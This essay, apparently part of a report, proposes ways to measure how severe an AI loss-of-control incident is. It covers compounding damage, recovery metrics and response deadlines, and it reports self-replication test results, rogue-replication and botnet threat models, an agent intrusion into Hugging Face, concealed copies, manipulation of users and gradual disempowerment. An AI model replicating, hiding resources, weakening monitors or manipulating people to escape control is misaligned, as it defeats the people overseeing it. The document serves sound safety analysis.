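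Option value also gives people who care only about consequences a reason to regret losing control to a system that will probably govern well. If a bad manager would have cost the port only $60 million, the port could expect to gain $20 million even if it could not dismiss the system. It would expect no damage, but its expected gain would be $30 million smaller than if its directors could still dismiss the system.

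*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents what amounts to an option-value argument about AI development as a whole. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance it would need to slow down later, when doing so will matter more.

Option value depends on people learning something before they have to choose. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the uncertainty. If the port's directors could never find out how well the system was performing, they would be no better placed to decide next year than today, and the option value would be zero. The ability to switch a system off is therefore worth much less if nobody can tell when to use it.

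Both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Officials facing a runaway AI system might have a similar choice between a shutdown that harms hospital patients and a delay that lets the system spread. Option value doesn't automatically favour either choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that uncertainty favours flexibility in more situations than economists generally recognise, but that this rule fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

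The few estimates of option value vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, in which the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount people would pay. A study of Costa Rican forests found that option value mattered far less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Analysts therefore can't add a standard percentage to the severity of every irreversible AI incident.

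### Damage that doubles every week

Even if people eventually regain control, a slow recovery can be far worse than a quick one. Suppose damage starts at a rate of $r_0$ dollars a day and that this rate grows continuously at $g$ a day until people stop it after $T$ days. The total is

$$D(T) = \int_0^T r_0 e^{gt}\,dt = \frac{r_0}{g}\left(e^{gT} - 1\right).$$

The table shows the result if damage starts at $1 million a day and its rate grows at 10% a day.

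| Days until people stop it | Total damage | Cost of one more day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6.5 million | $1.7 million |
| 10 | $17 million | $2.9 million |
| 30 | $191 million | $21 million |
| 60 | $4.0 billion | $424 million |

A 60-day incident lasts twelve times as long as a 5-day one but does about 620 times as much damage, because the daily rate of damage doubles roughly every seven days. About half of the 60-day total comes in the last week.

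Not every incident grows like this. An agent that deletes a database does its damage once, and a system that spreads through vulnerable computers slows as it runs out of them. Slowing the growth can matter as much as ending it. At 5% a day, the 60-day total would be $382 million, less than a tenth of the total at 10%.

The growth model also affects when a costly shutdown is worth it. Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities should restrict critical infrastructure once the damage from an incident roughly equals the damage the restrictions would do. This keeps the response proportionate, but it compares the shutdown with past damage, which no shutdown can prevent. Suppose a shutdown would cost $1 billion, and slower methods would end the incident on day 60. Under this rule, authorities would wait until about day 46, when damage reaches $1 billion. A shutdown on day 5 would cost the same and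 prevent almost $1 billion more damage.

On day 5, however, nobody knows that the incident will last until day 60. If it would have ended by itself on day 10, the $1 billion shutdown would have prevented only about $11 million of damage. Waiting a day or two to learn more can therefore be sensible early on, when each day costs little, but it becomes harder to justify as the daily cost rises.

### When recovery never comes

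If nobody ever stops the damage, the formula has no finite total. Growth at 10% a day couldn't continue for long, because the total would pass $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, after 161 days. But even a constant loss of $1 million a day adds up to an infinite amount if it lasts forever. A severity scale needs some way to handle this, such as capping the total, discounting future losses, or putting permanent cases in their own category.

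A cap is simple, but it largely determines the ranking. With a cap of $100 trillion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of endless damage counts as an expected loss of $100 billion, and raising the cap tenfold raises that loss to $1 trillion. It's hard to imagine what evidence could settle which cap is right. A cap also gives human extinction the same score as any lesser disaster whose damage reaches the cap.

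Discounting gives less weight to later losses. A permanent loss of $c$ a year, discounted at a rate of $\delta$ a year, has a present value of $c/\delta$. A loss of $1 million a day is $365 million a year, which has a present value of about $12 billion at 3% and $36.5 billion at 1%. People disagree about the rate, partly because discounting harm to future people treats it as less important merely because it comes later. If the damage grows faster than the discount rate, its present value is infinite.

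Analysts also risk counting irreversibility twice if they both add option value and lower the discount rate on future benefits to allow for it. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) shows that the two adjustments are equivalent under certain conditions.

Putting irreversible harm in a separate category avoids inventing a numerical weight for it, but someone still has to decide where the category ranks. If it always ranks first, an idle AI copy that nobody can recover counts as more severe than a pandemic that kills millions. Otherwise, graders still need a way to weigh permanent harm against temporary harm, which the category was meant to make unnecessary.

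It seems best to record permanence in its own category and give a range of totals when someone needs to compare the case with other risks. Graders should state the cap and discount rate behind the range and include only permanent damage, because a permanent loss of control may cause damage for only a week.

### Four quantities to measure

People can measure much of recovery without deciding whether a loss is permanent. Gruetzemacher divides the work after detection into three stages: containment stops the incident from getting worse, neutralisation makes sure the system can't start again, and recovery repairs the damage from both the incident and the response. Together with detection, these stages suggest four quantities to measure.

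| Quantity | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time from the first unsanctioned action to the first alarm that staff act on | Investigators may later discover an earlier start |
| Time to stop | Time from that alarm until independent records show that the activity has ended | An operator's screen may confirm a shutdown that didn't reach every process |
| Share of copies found | Copies found, divided by the estimated total | Dormant copies may be harder to find than active ones |
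| Cost of restoring trusted systems | Spending until the owners have good reason to rely on their systems again | A low cost may mean that nobody checked properly |

The share of copies found requires an estimate of how many copies exist. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and one of their methods would work here. Two teams search separately. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ copies, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

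$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one team finds 40 copies, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together the teams have found 46 different copies, or 92% of that total. The two searches have to be independent. As with planted deployments, the estimate will be too low if some copies are unusually well hidden.

Deleting even a very high share of the copies may not be enough if the rest can multiply. If responders delete 99% and the remaining 1% grow by 10% a day, there will be as many as before in about seven weeks. Gruetzemacher therefore warns against relaxing containment before neutralising the threat, which would return responders to where they started. He notes that they could be sure of success by leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely, but the burden would keep growing.

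Restoring trusted systems after an intrusion can cost more than repairing what broke. A hospital may have to rebuild computers that still work because it can't tell whether anyone has tampered with them. Gruetzemacher would also judge a recovery by its option value, meaning whether it keeps future options open, which repair costs don't include. By that standard, restoring the electricity would be inadequate if power over society stayed concentrated in a few hands.

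### Meeting a deadline

Whether a response is fast enough depends on what the AI system is doing. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 opinion piece on military AI in Eurasia Review, proposes that control of an operation has failed when the people responsible can't prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authority "within the time the mission requires". This test doesn't require proof that the system meant to disobey.

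The response has to include detecting the problem, deciding what to do, intervening and confirming that the intervention worked. In symbols, people have control only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{confirm}} \leq T_{\text{harm}},$$

where $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until the harm becomes unacceptable. A half-hour response may be quick enough for a system that orders office supplies but hopeless for one that runs a chemical plant. Chin and colleagues likewise include too little reaction time among the ways of losing control.

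The Eurasia Review piece warns that an average can hide missed deadlines. If nine interventions take ten minutes each and the tenth takes five hours, the average is 39 minutes. A company with a one-hour deadline might be satisfied with that average, even though one intervention in ten missed the deadline.

A short time to stop an incident can also be misleading if it took a long time to detect. The same article describes an incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, isolated machines within an hour of staff noticing unusual data transfers during an evaluation. That hour doesn't include how long the agents had already been exceeding their limits. The Hugging Face intrusion reportedly lasted for days.

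Meeting the deadline is a clear and practical test that a company could rehearse. But the test is pass or fail, so stopping a system one minute late counts the same as never stopping it. Although the test can show when a loss of control began, grading the severity still requires knowing how long it lasted and how much damage it did.

The article also treats missing evidence as a separate condition, in which control is "unverified". It says that in a consequential mission, the organisation should then reduce the system's permissions until it can show that its control works. Putting the burden of proof on the organisation is sensible, since it could otherwise keep a dangerous system running because its records were too poor for anyone to prove that something was wrong.

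### What slows a response down

RAND research on the whole response suggests that deciding what to do could take longer than doing it. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same two-hour exercise four times with different people playing senior American officials. The participants faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

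Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Many thought an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far. They wanted better tools for analysing AI systems, backups for critical infrastructure, and a plan written before the crisis. The scenario included the spread from the start, so the exercise isn't evidence that it is likely. The exercise does show how a week of uncertainty about the cause can use up the time when containment would be easiest.

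*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In its scenario, criminals used an AI model for cyberattacks, which is misuse rather than loss of control. Without agreed triggers for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing. At 10% growth a day, a week of debate would roughly double the final damage.

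Somani and colleagues therefore recommend that developers agree in advance how to escalate an incident, practise regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They warn that containment may not work at all if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. The speed of detection could then determine whether recovery is possible, as well as how much it costs.

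If ordinary containment failed, governments would have only drastic options. In a November 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer explored three that the United States could in theory use alone and at short notice: shutting down the global internet, releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system, and detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude to disable electronics. Any of these could do more damage than the incident, so a severity score should include the harm caused by the response and list it separately.

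### Can anyone know in advance?

An obvious objection to grading irreversibility is that people can't judge it at the time, and may not be able to judge it even afterwards. If a scale required proof, graders could never record a loss of control as permanent, because investigators who haven't found an escaped copy after ten years might still find it in the eleventh.

An incident's grade could include a provisional estimate of the chance of recovery and a date for reviewing it, much as doctors make a prognosis for an injury and revise it. The estimate could be based partly on what the system needs to keep running. Gruetzemacher lists the infrastructure an AI system would need to keep operating on a large scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. People can probably recover control of a system that depends entirely on a data centre whose owner can cut the power, but they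 may not be able to if it has spread to equipment that nobody can identify.

Analysts also have to account for incidents that are still open, because leaving them out can make the average duration too short. Suppose eight of ten incidents ended after an average of five days, and the other two are still going after 100. Leaving out the open incidents gives an average of five days, while including them gives at least 24. Medical researchers routinely correct for the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study.

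A harder objection is that recoverability depends less on the AI system than on how well people have prepared. The same failure might close one hospital for a month but inconvenience another for only an afternoon because its staff regularly practise working on paper. Gruetzemacher even thinks preparation can turn an impossible recovery from a loss of control into an extremely costly one, for example if people can shut down power stations by a physical means that no cyberattack can bypass.

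According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters in its emergency planning, and a national standards committee issued a guide to responding to them in September 2025. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy because damaging AI incidents may become persistent.

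Seismologists solved a similar problem by using two measurements. Magnitude describes an earthquake's size at its source, while intensity describes the shaking and its effects at a particular place. A scale for loss of control could likewise record both how hard the system would be to stop for a society with a standard level of preparation and how hard it was for the people who actually had to stop it. The first number would be more useful for judging the system, and the second for judging the harm.

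Preparation can also make leaders willing to act sooner. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know people will still have food, medicine and a working government afterwards. Stockpiles and backup generators may therefore shorten the time it takes to stop the AI, as well as reduce the cost of recovery.

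## Can severity be measured by the resources an AI system acquires?

One obvious way to grade an incident is by the resources the AI system holds, because an investigator may know what these are even without being able to tell whether anyone will ever regain control of the system. For example, the investigator may know that it has $3 million, 400 rented processors and the passwords to a payroll system.

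| Resource | Possible unit | What it allows | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars | Buying most of the other resources | A bank or exchange that can identify the account |
| Computing power | Processor-hours | Running more copies, or running them faster | The owner of the machines |
| Accounts and credentials | Number, and what each one opens | Acting in somebody else's name | Whoever issued them |
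| Copies of itself | Copies running | Working in parallel and surviving a shutdown | The owner of each machine |
| Human helpers | People | Physical work and signatures | The helpers themselves, by stopping |
| Infrastructure | People served | Withholding power, water or transport | Operators with a manual override |

### Why resources are thought to track danger

Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, whether that is curing a disease, winning at chess or avoiding shutdown. Even if analysts don't know a misaligned system's goal, they can therefore expect that it might seek resources and that it could do more with them.

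Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They imagine an agent that moves between states of the world and has a goal, $R$, which assigns a reward to each state. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the most reward the agent could collect in total from state $s$ onwards, if each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The power available in state $s$ is an average over possible goals:

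$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the current state, which the agent gets regardless of what it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can move to any of $k$ places and must then stay there. Its goal gives each place a random reward between 0 and 1. It will choose the best place, which on average is worth $k/(k+1)$. Its power is therefore 0.5 with one place to go, 0.75 with three and 0.9 with nine. Going from one option to three adds 0.25, but going from three to nine adds only 0.15.

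Even on a definition that supports grading by resources, a system with three times the resources isn't necessarily three times as powerful. Its power can also more than triple, because some resources are useless below a minimum amount. For example, a system may gain nothing from having half the memory it needs to run a model.

Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments the best strategy for most goals tends to keep more options open. Their proof concerns agents that pursue their goals perfectly, which no trained model does. Their definition of power measures what an agent could achieve, not what people would lose. Bales pointed out that one can grow without the other.

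In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith uses a looser idea of power, as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. In the fourth step of his six-step argument, AI systems seek power in unintended ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of harm, in 2021 dollars. In the fifth, these failures grow until they permanently disempower almost all of humanity. He gave the fifth step a 40% chance if the first four had occurred. Carlsmith treats power-seeking as the cause of the harm, but he measures the harm by damage and disempowerment, and doesn't specify how much money or computing power a system would need.

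### Can models get resources and keep them?

In 2024 METR described a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI agents get money, use it to obtain computing power, and run a growing number of copies that nobody can shut down. A rogue deployment in METR's sense could stay on its developer's servers, whereas rogue replication requires outside resources. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, explains in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that a developer can't unplug a system running on hardware it doesn't control, and that whoever pays for the hardware may not know the system is there.

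Researchers have tested parts of this pathway separately. Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, copying them onto other computers and persisting there. The best of the five models tested had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families. When the researchers used only the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that threshold in nine families. The threshold is lenient, since a model that succeeds on just 7% of tries would meet it.

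The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and stay there. A score based on resources might therefore rise well before a system became hard to remove. The tests used simplified environments, and AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

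Palisade Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, later tested whether agents could break into other computers and set up working copies there. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Some of those agents ran on Claude and GPT models, which have no access to their own weights, so they installed a different model, Qwen. The results for these agents show that they could set up a working AI system on a computer they had broken into, but not that they could steal their own weights from their developers.

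Palisade also built a simulator in which each copy makes more copies and never runs out of targets. The simulation produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, with the number doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit because its test computers had weak defences and it told the agents which ones to attack. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly adds in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous.

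Smaller models would be easier to move and hide. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe Anthropic's tests of models that might run on household devices. One with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran, but slowly.

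A separate test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Of the freely downloadable models that Anthropic tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed every step, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't combine them. Their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% when they left notes for later copies. Anthropic extended past trends to estimate that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

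Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux distribution, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Anthropic's software had launched the programs, the researchers had told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. His objection is a good reason not to treat the trials as a forecast for defended networks, or as evidence that a model would spread without instructions. It matters less for the narrower finding that cheap devices can host a model, because that finding doesn't depend on how the model got there.

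### The botnet warning

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He estimated the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Amodei was extrapolating from an attack that July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He accepted that the attack had done little economic damage, but thought that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have been catastrophic (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*).

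Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* replies that the severity of an outcome does not make it likely. The article uses an example from 1942, when scientists wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later. The article argues that AI analysts should likewise examine demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately.

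That is sound advice, and the claim about the whole internet hasn't met the standard. But Bethe could rely on known physics, whereas nobody has an equivalent theory of what a swarm of agents would do, so a calculation may not be available in time. The reply also mostly concerns probability and doesn't settle how severe a botnet of a given size would be.

Security experts disagree about how serious a threat AI agents pose to the internet. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify calls a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible and says it would be more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, thinks persistent swarms of agents could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. According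 to Hürriyet Daily News, a single faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in 2024. A system with access to one such supplier could therefore be more dangerous than one that controls a million hijacked televisions.

Existing botnets also show that the number of devices is a poor measure of severity. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 1.8 million Android devices that Cybernews had reported on in 2025. If every device were like Anthropic's TV boxes, running one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model would take 15 of them. The whole botnet could then host 120,000 slow copies of a fairly weak model, on hardware worth about $99 million.

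Anthropic expects such a system to double every few days. Growing from one copy to 120,000 would take about seven weeks at three days per doubling, but less than 15 hours at the rate in Palisade's simulator. Early in an incident, responders would need to know the growth rate more urgently than the current total.

### What a price leaves out

Computing power has a market price, so it might seem easy to convert into dollars. Suppose a system controls 10,000 processors that cost $2 an hour to rent. Over a year, the bill is

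$$10{,}000 \times \$2 \times 8{,}760 = \$175.2 \text{ million}.$$

The $175 million figure makes the system look comparable to a cyberattack that costs that much, but it is the price of access to the processors, not an estimate of harm. If the system took the processors from a company that needed them, that company might lose around $175 million. If it paid for them with money it had earned lawfully, the owner has lost nothing. The bill is tiny by Carlsmith's trillion-dollar standard, which it would take about 5,700 years to reach. Yet a system could do a trillion dollars of damage in much less time.

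The price also changes for reasons unrelated to danger. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, the score halves even though the system can do exactly what it could before. Investigators would do better to record the number and type of processors and how long the system held them. Duration matters because a system stopped after a day will have used only $480,000 of computing.

Most importantly, a measure of acquired resources omits which AI systems the processors are running. In January, Amodei predicted that by about 2027 computing clusters would be able to run millions of AI systems at superhuman speed, and that these systems together would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to (Fortune, 2026). Today's weakest chatbots would have no such chance if they ran on the same clusters.

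AISI's success rates can illustrate the difference, although they come from simplified tests and are weak evidence about real networks. Suppose every copy of a system tries to make one more copy each day, and succeeds with probability $p$. After 30 days, the expected number of copies has grown by a factor of $(1+p)^{30}$. If $p$ is 5%, 10,000 copies become about 43,000. If $p$ is 60%, a single copy becomes about 1.3 million. A scale based on holdings on the first day would grade the first system as more severe, even though the second is expected to have far more copies after 30 days.

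The price also doesn't measure how easily somebody could take the processors back. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an AI botnet would be on a "leash" that ordinary botnets don't have, because it needs a model and computing power. A company that supplies the model can cut it off, and attackers who use a freely available model still have to pay for computing. If one firm rents out all 10,000 processors, it can end the incident, whereas thousands of people would have to act if the processors belonged to 3,000 households.

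John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most capable models have little room to spread, because few places in the world can host them. The models that could spread most widely are, for now, much weaker than the ones people fear most. That is somewhat reassuring, but developers keep fitting more ability into small models.

### Entrusted, persuaded or concealed

People gave AI systems most of the resources those systems control. AISI found that people were increasingly entrusting agents with important activities such as transferring assets. Suppose a pension fund lets an agent manage $5 billion, while another agent steals $50,000. The fund's agent controls 100,000 times as much, although nothing has gone wrong at the fund.

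One correction is to count only what the owners couldn't recover before the system did anything harmful. If a system holds $H$ and its owners could recover a share $r$ in time, the amount at risk is $(1-r)H$. If the fund could recover 99.9% of its money, $5 million would still be at risk, 100 times what the thief took. Lawful delegation can therefore put more at risk than theft. But the theft is much better evidence that an agent will act against people's wishes, so a record should include both the amount at risk and how the system got it.

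Even an agent that copies itself may have a legitimate reason. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes tests in which researchers give agents ordinary jobs, such as balancing the load between servers, and count the copies each agent makes of itself. An agent that starts a second copy to handle heavy traffic may be doing its job well. If it starts 50 when two would be enough, or leaves the extra copies running after traffic falls, its operators have a reason to investigate.

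Influence is harder to record because it has no market price. If an agent persuades a hospital manager to give it the keys to the building's network, an investigator can list the keys but not the trust that led the manager to hand them over. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. A resource count would then include the influence only after the system had used it to get something else. The cost of bribing the manager would be a poor measure of that influence, because someone who would refuse any bribe might still believe a lie.

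Systems can also conceal what they have. A system may hold an account in another person's name or keep an idle copy of itself on a machine whose owner never checks it. A total based on known holdings will make an incident look less severe if the system hid some of its resources. Investigators could report a range from what they have confirmed to what the system had the opportunity to acquire, but for a system with internet access the upper end might be almost meaningless.

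### Endpoint, multiplier or warning sign?

The resources an AI system acquires are a poor measure of severity. An AI agent that manages a pension fund can control billions without harming anyone. When taking resources does hurt someone, as when a hospital loses its computers, the harm already counts as physical or economic damage.

Resources are more useful as a multiplier, because a misaligned system can usually do more damage with more of them. A scale that estimates the expected damage after a loss of control should include resources in that estimate rather than give them separate points. But analysts can't simply multiply by the amount held. The benefit of extra resources may shrink, or may appear only above a minimum, and it depends heavily on the system's ability. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria et al., 2025), a test of self-replication, gives models separate levels for replicating and for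 persisting, as well as an overall score. Incident records could also keep replication and persistence separate, so that a large number of copies doesn't obscure that one switch would stop them all.

For now, the strongest case is for treating unauthorised acquisition as a warning sign. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, access and ability to cause a loss of control once a malfunction or misalignment triggers it. On that account, the resources come before the loss of control, so responders who notice them early may still be able to close accounts and switch off machines.

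A warning sign doesn't require proof of intent, just as endangerment in criminal law doesn't. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Hürriyet Daily News that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what their training rewarded, on test systems with very lax security. Even if he is right, an agent that rents computers without authorisation to help it finish a task leaves its operators with machines to find and shut down. The first such rental might cost $20 and deserve the lowest grade for harm, but it would still be worth reporting the same day.

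## Is loss of control a point that is crossed or a gradual decline?

Investigators can date an agent's first unauthorised rental of a computer to the minute, and they could probably date an escape or a coup to the day. But people might also lose control too gradually for anyone to say which day it happened. For example, a company's staff might have to approve an AI system's decisions, but read slightly fewer of them each month before approving them, until after three years they read none.

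Barrett and colleagues distinguish decisive loss of control, an open and quick takeover, from accumulative loss, in which threats and weaknesses build up until something triggers a collapse. Accumulative loss therefore also involves an event, but the trigger may be minor. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, many AI systems are likely to contribute to the build-up without any one of them causing the outcome. An analyst who recorded only the final event would therefore blame it for an outcome that had many causes.

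### Active and passive loss

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* separates active from passive loss of control. In active loss, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it is doing. In passive loss, people stop exercising control because the system's decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to oversee, or because they trust it so much that they no longer check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that competition may push people to delegate important decisions.

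Both active and passive loss of control can be sudden or gradual. An AI system could actively weaken its monitors a little at a time over a year. A government could passively lose control in one night by handing its air defences to an AI system that nobody can override.

Researchers have paid most attention to active loss that nobody intended. METR's 2026 assessment, for example, covered rogue deployments, which run without permission, but not authorised systems that undermine human control indirectly. Passive loss is harder to investigate because every system involved may be doing what its owner asked, with no misbehaviour to find.

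### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies gradually. They start from the premise that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to keep them running.

In the economy, companies replace human workers as AI systems become better or cheaper. Companies also let AI systems decide what to produce and where to invest, because companies that keep slower human managers fall behind. People lose their wages and the influence they had when employers needed them.

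In culture, AI systems produce more and more of what people read, watch and talk to. Until now, a society whose ideas stopped its members from working or staying alive would have done badly against its rivals. Once human work is no longer necessary, that check weakens, and ideas that harm people can spread more easily. Some AI-produced content may also exploit psychological weaknesses.

States have had reason to listen to their citizens because they depended on citizens' labour. If AI systems do the work, that reason weakens, while AI gives governments new ways to influence what people believe and do. Officials may also come to rely on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out the law.

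Changes in one domain then reinforce changes in the others. According to a related conference paper, *Position* (Kulveit et al., 2025), economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, while cultural change alters how people behave as consumers and voters. People who might have used their votes to protect their incomes could have less political influence and less wish to use it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and even lead to extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes resources that the economy might put to other uses. They conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent this outcome.

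The argument has no obvious endpoint. *Dimensional Characterization* follows one version of it to a measurable harm, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic necessities. But Kulveit and colleagues would presumably consider people disempowered well before they went hungry, and a generous welfare system could keep everyone fed without restoring any of their influence.

### Who would be left in charge?

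*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that this would disempower everyone. Some people will still own companies and AI systems. If the systems earn nothing, all the income goes to their human owners, and if they do earn, governments can tax them. A few people would probably become extremely powerful as a result.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership depends on a state to enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may be left with nothing. Receiving income is also different from deciding how to use it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king has hardly any say in what it collects or how to spend the money, whereas medieval kings had a large say in both under its predecessors.

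On culture, the commentary argues that people with money will decide what sells, and that others will copy those who are visibly flourishing and avoid whatever has ruined their neighbours. But culture also shapes what people want, so if AI systems produce most culture, consumer demand isn't an independent check.

The commentary's most persuasive argument is that the few dozen leaders of the most powerful countries and AI companies would be unlikely to let themselves lose power, since truthful AI advisers could warn them and they would have every reason to cooperate. Its guess is that, if researchers had solved technical alignment, the disempowerment of all humans would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Defenders answer that some leaders might knowingly let AI take over after their deaths in exchange for lifelong wealth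 and power. Each leader who accepted this bargain would put those who refused at a greater disadvantage.

The English monarchy is an imperfect example of a gradual loss of power, because its decline over several centuries, smooth as it looks, happened partly through distinct events. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

The commentary's other main objection is that people who lose control gradually can study the problem as it develops and correct it with AI's help, whereas a sudden takeover may leave no time. On this view, a slow loss is less severe than a fast one with the same outcome. However, extra time reduces severity only if people remain able and willing to use it. The commentary also tries to construct the best case for the opposing view, in which the people who hand over the most to AI get ahead of those who hold back. They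 adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing and prefer AI systems that play down the danger, so fewer people want to correct the problem by the time it is obvious.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects from a sociological perspective that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations slowly converge until society collapses. In both this scenario and the one by Kulveit and colleagues, people move gradually towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, as they have done with earlier technologies.

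Expectations could also cause an abrupt break by themselves. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a similar break in society, caused by people anticipating a threshold in AI that may not have arrived. His historical comparisons are a good reason not to assume that a decline will continue at the same rate, though they don't show that resistance would succeed. People might reverse the decline, or a conflict over AI might do more damage than the decline would.

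### Indicators of a decline

An analyst who can't say when a gradual loss of control occurred can still track how much oversight people have. The table lists five indicators, with related findings from 2025 and 2026.

| Indicator | Related finding | What it doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI actions that a person or monitor reviews | OpenAI required monitoring whenever anybody ran its model Astra with tools | How many actions a person saw, or how many problems the monitor missed |
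| Time available to intervene | AISI isolated machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, as Eurasia Review reported | How long staff had before serious harm |
| Share of consequential decisions delegated | AISI found that people increasingly entrusted agents with activities such as transferring assets | The share of all such decisions |
| Readability of model reasoning | METR found that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks | How faithfully the writing reflects what determines a model's actions |
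| Ability to work without the system | In the fraction experiment cited by Chin and colleagues, people who lost their AI assistant scored 16 percentage points lower than people who never had one | Whether a hospital or ministry could manage |

Only the fraction experiment measures how much ability was lost, and it used a short, low-stakes task. The other findings show what to track but don't measure how far control has declined.

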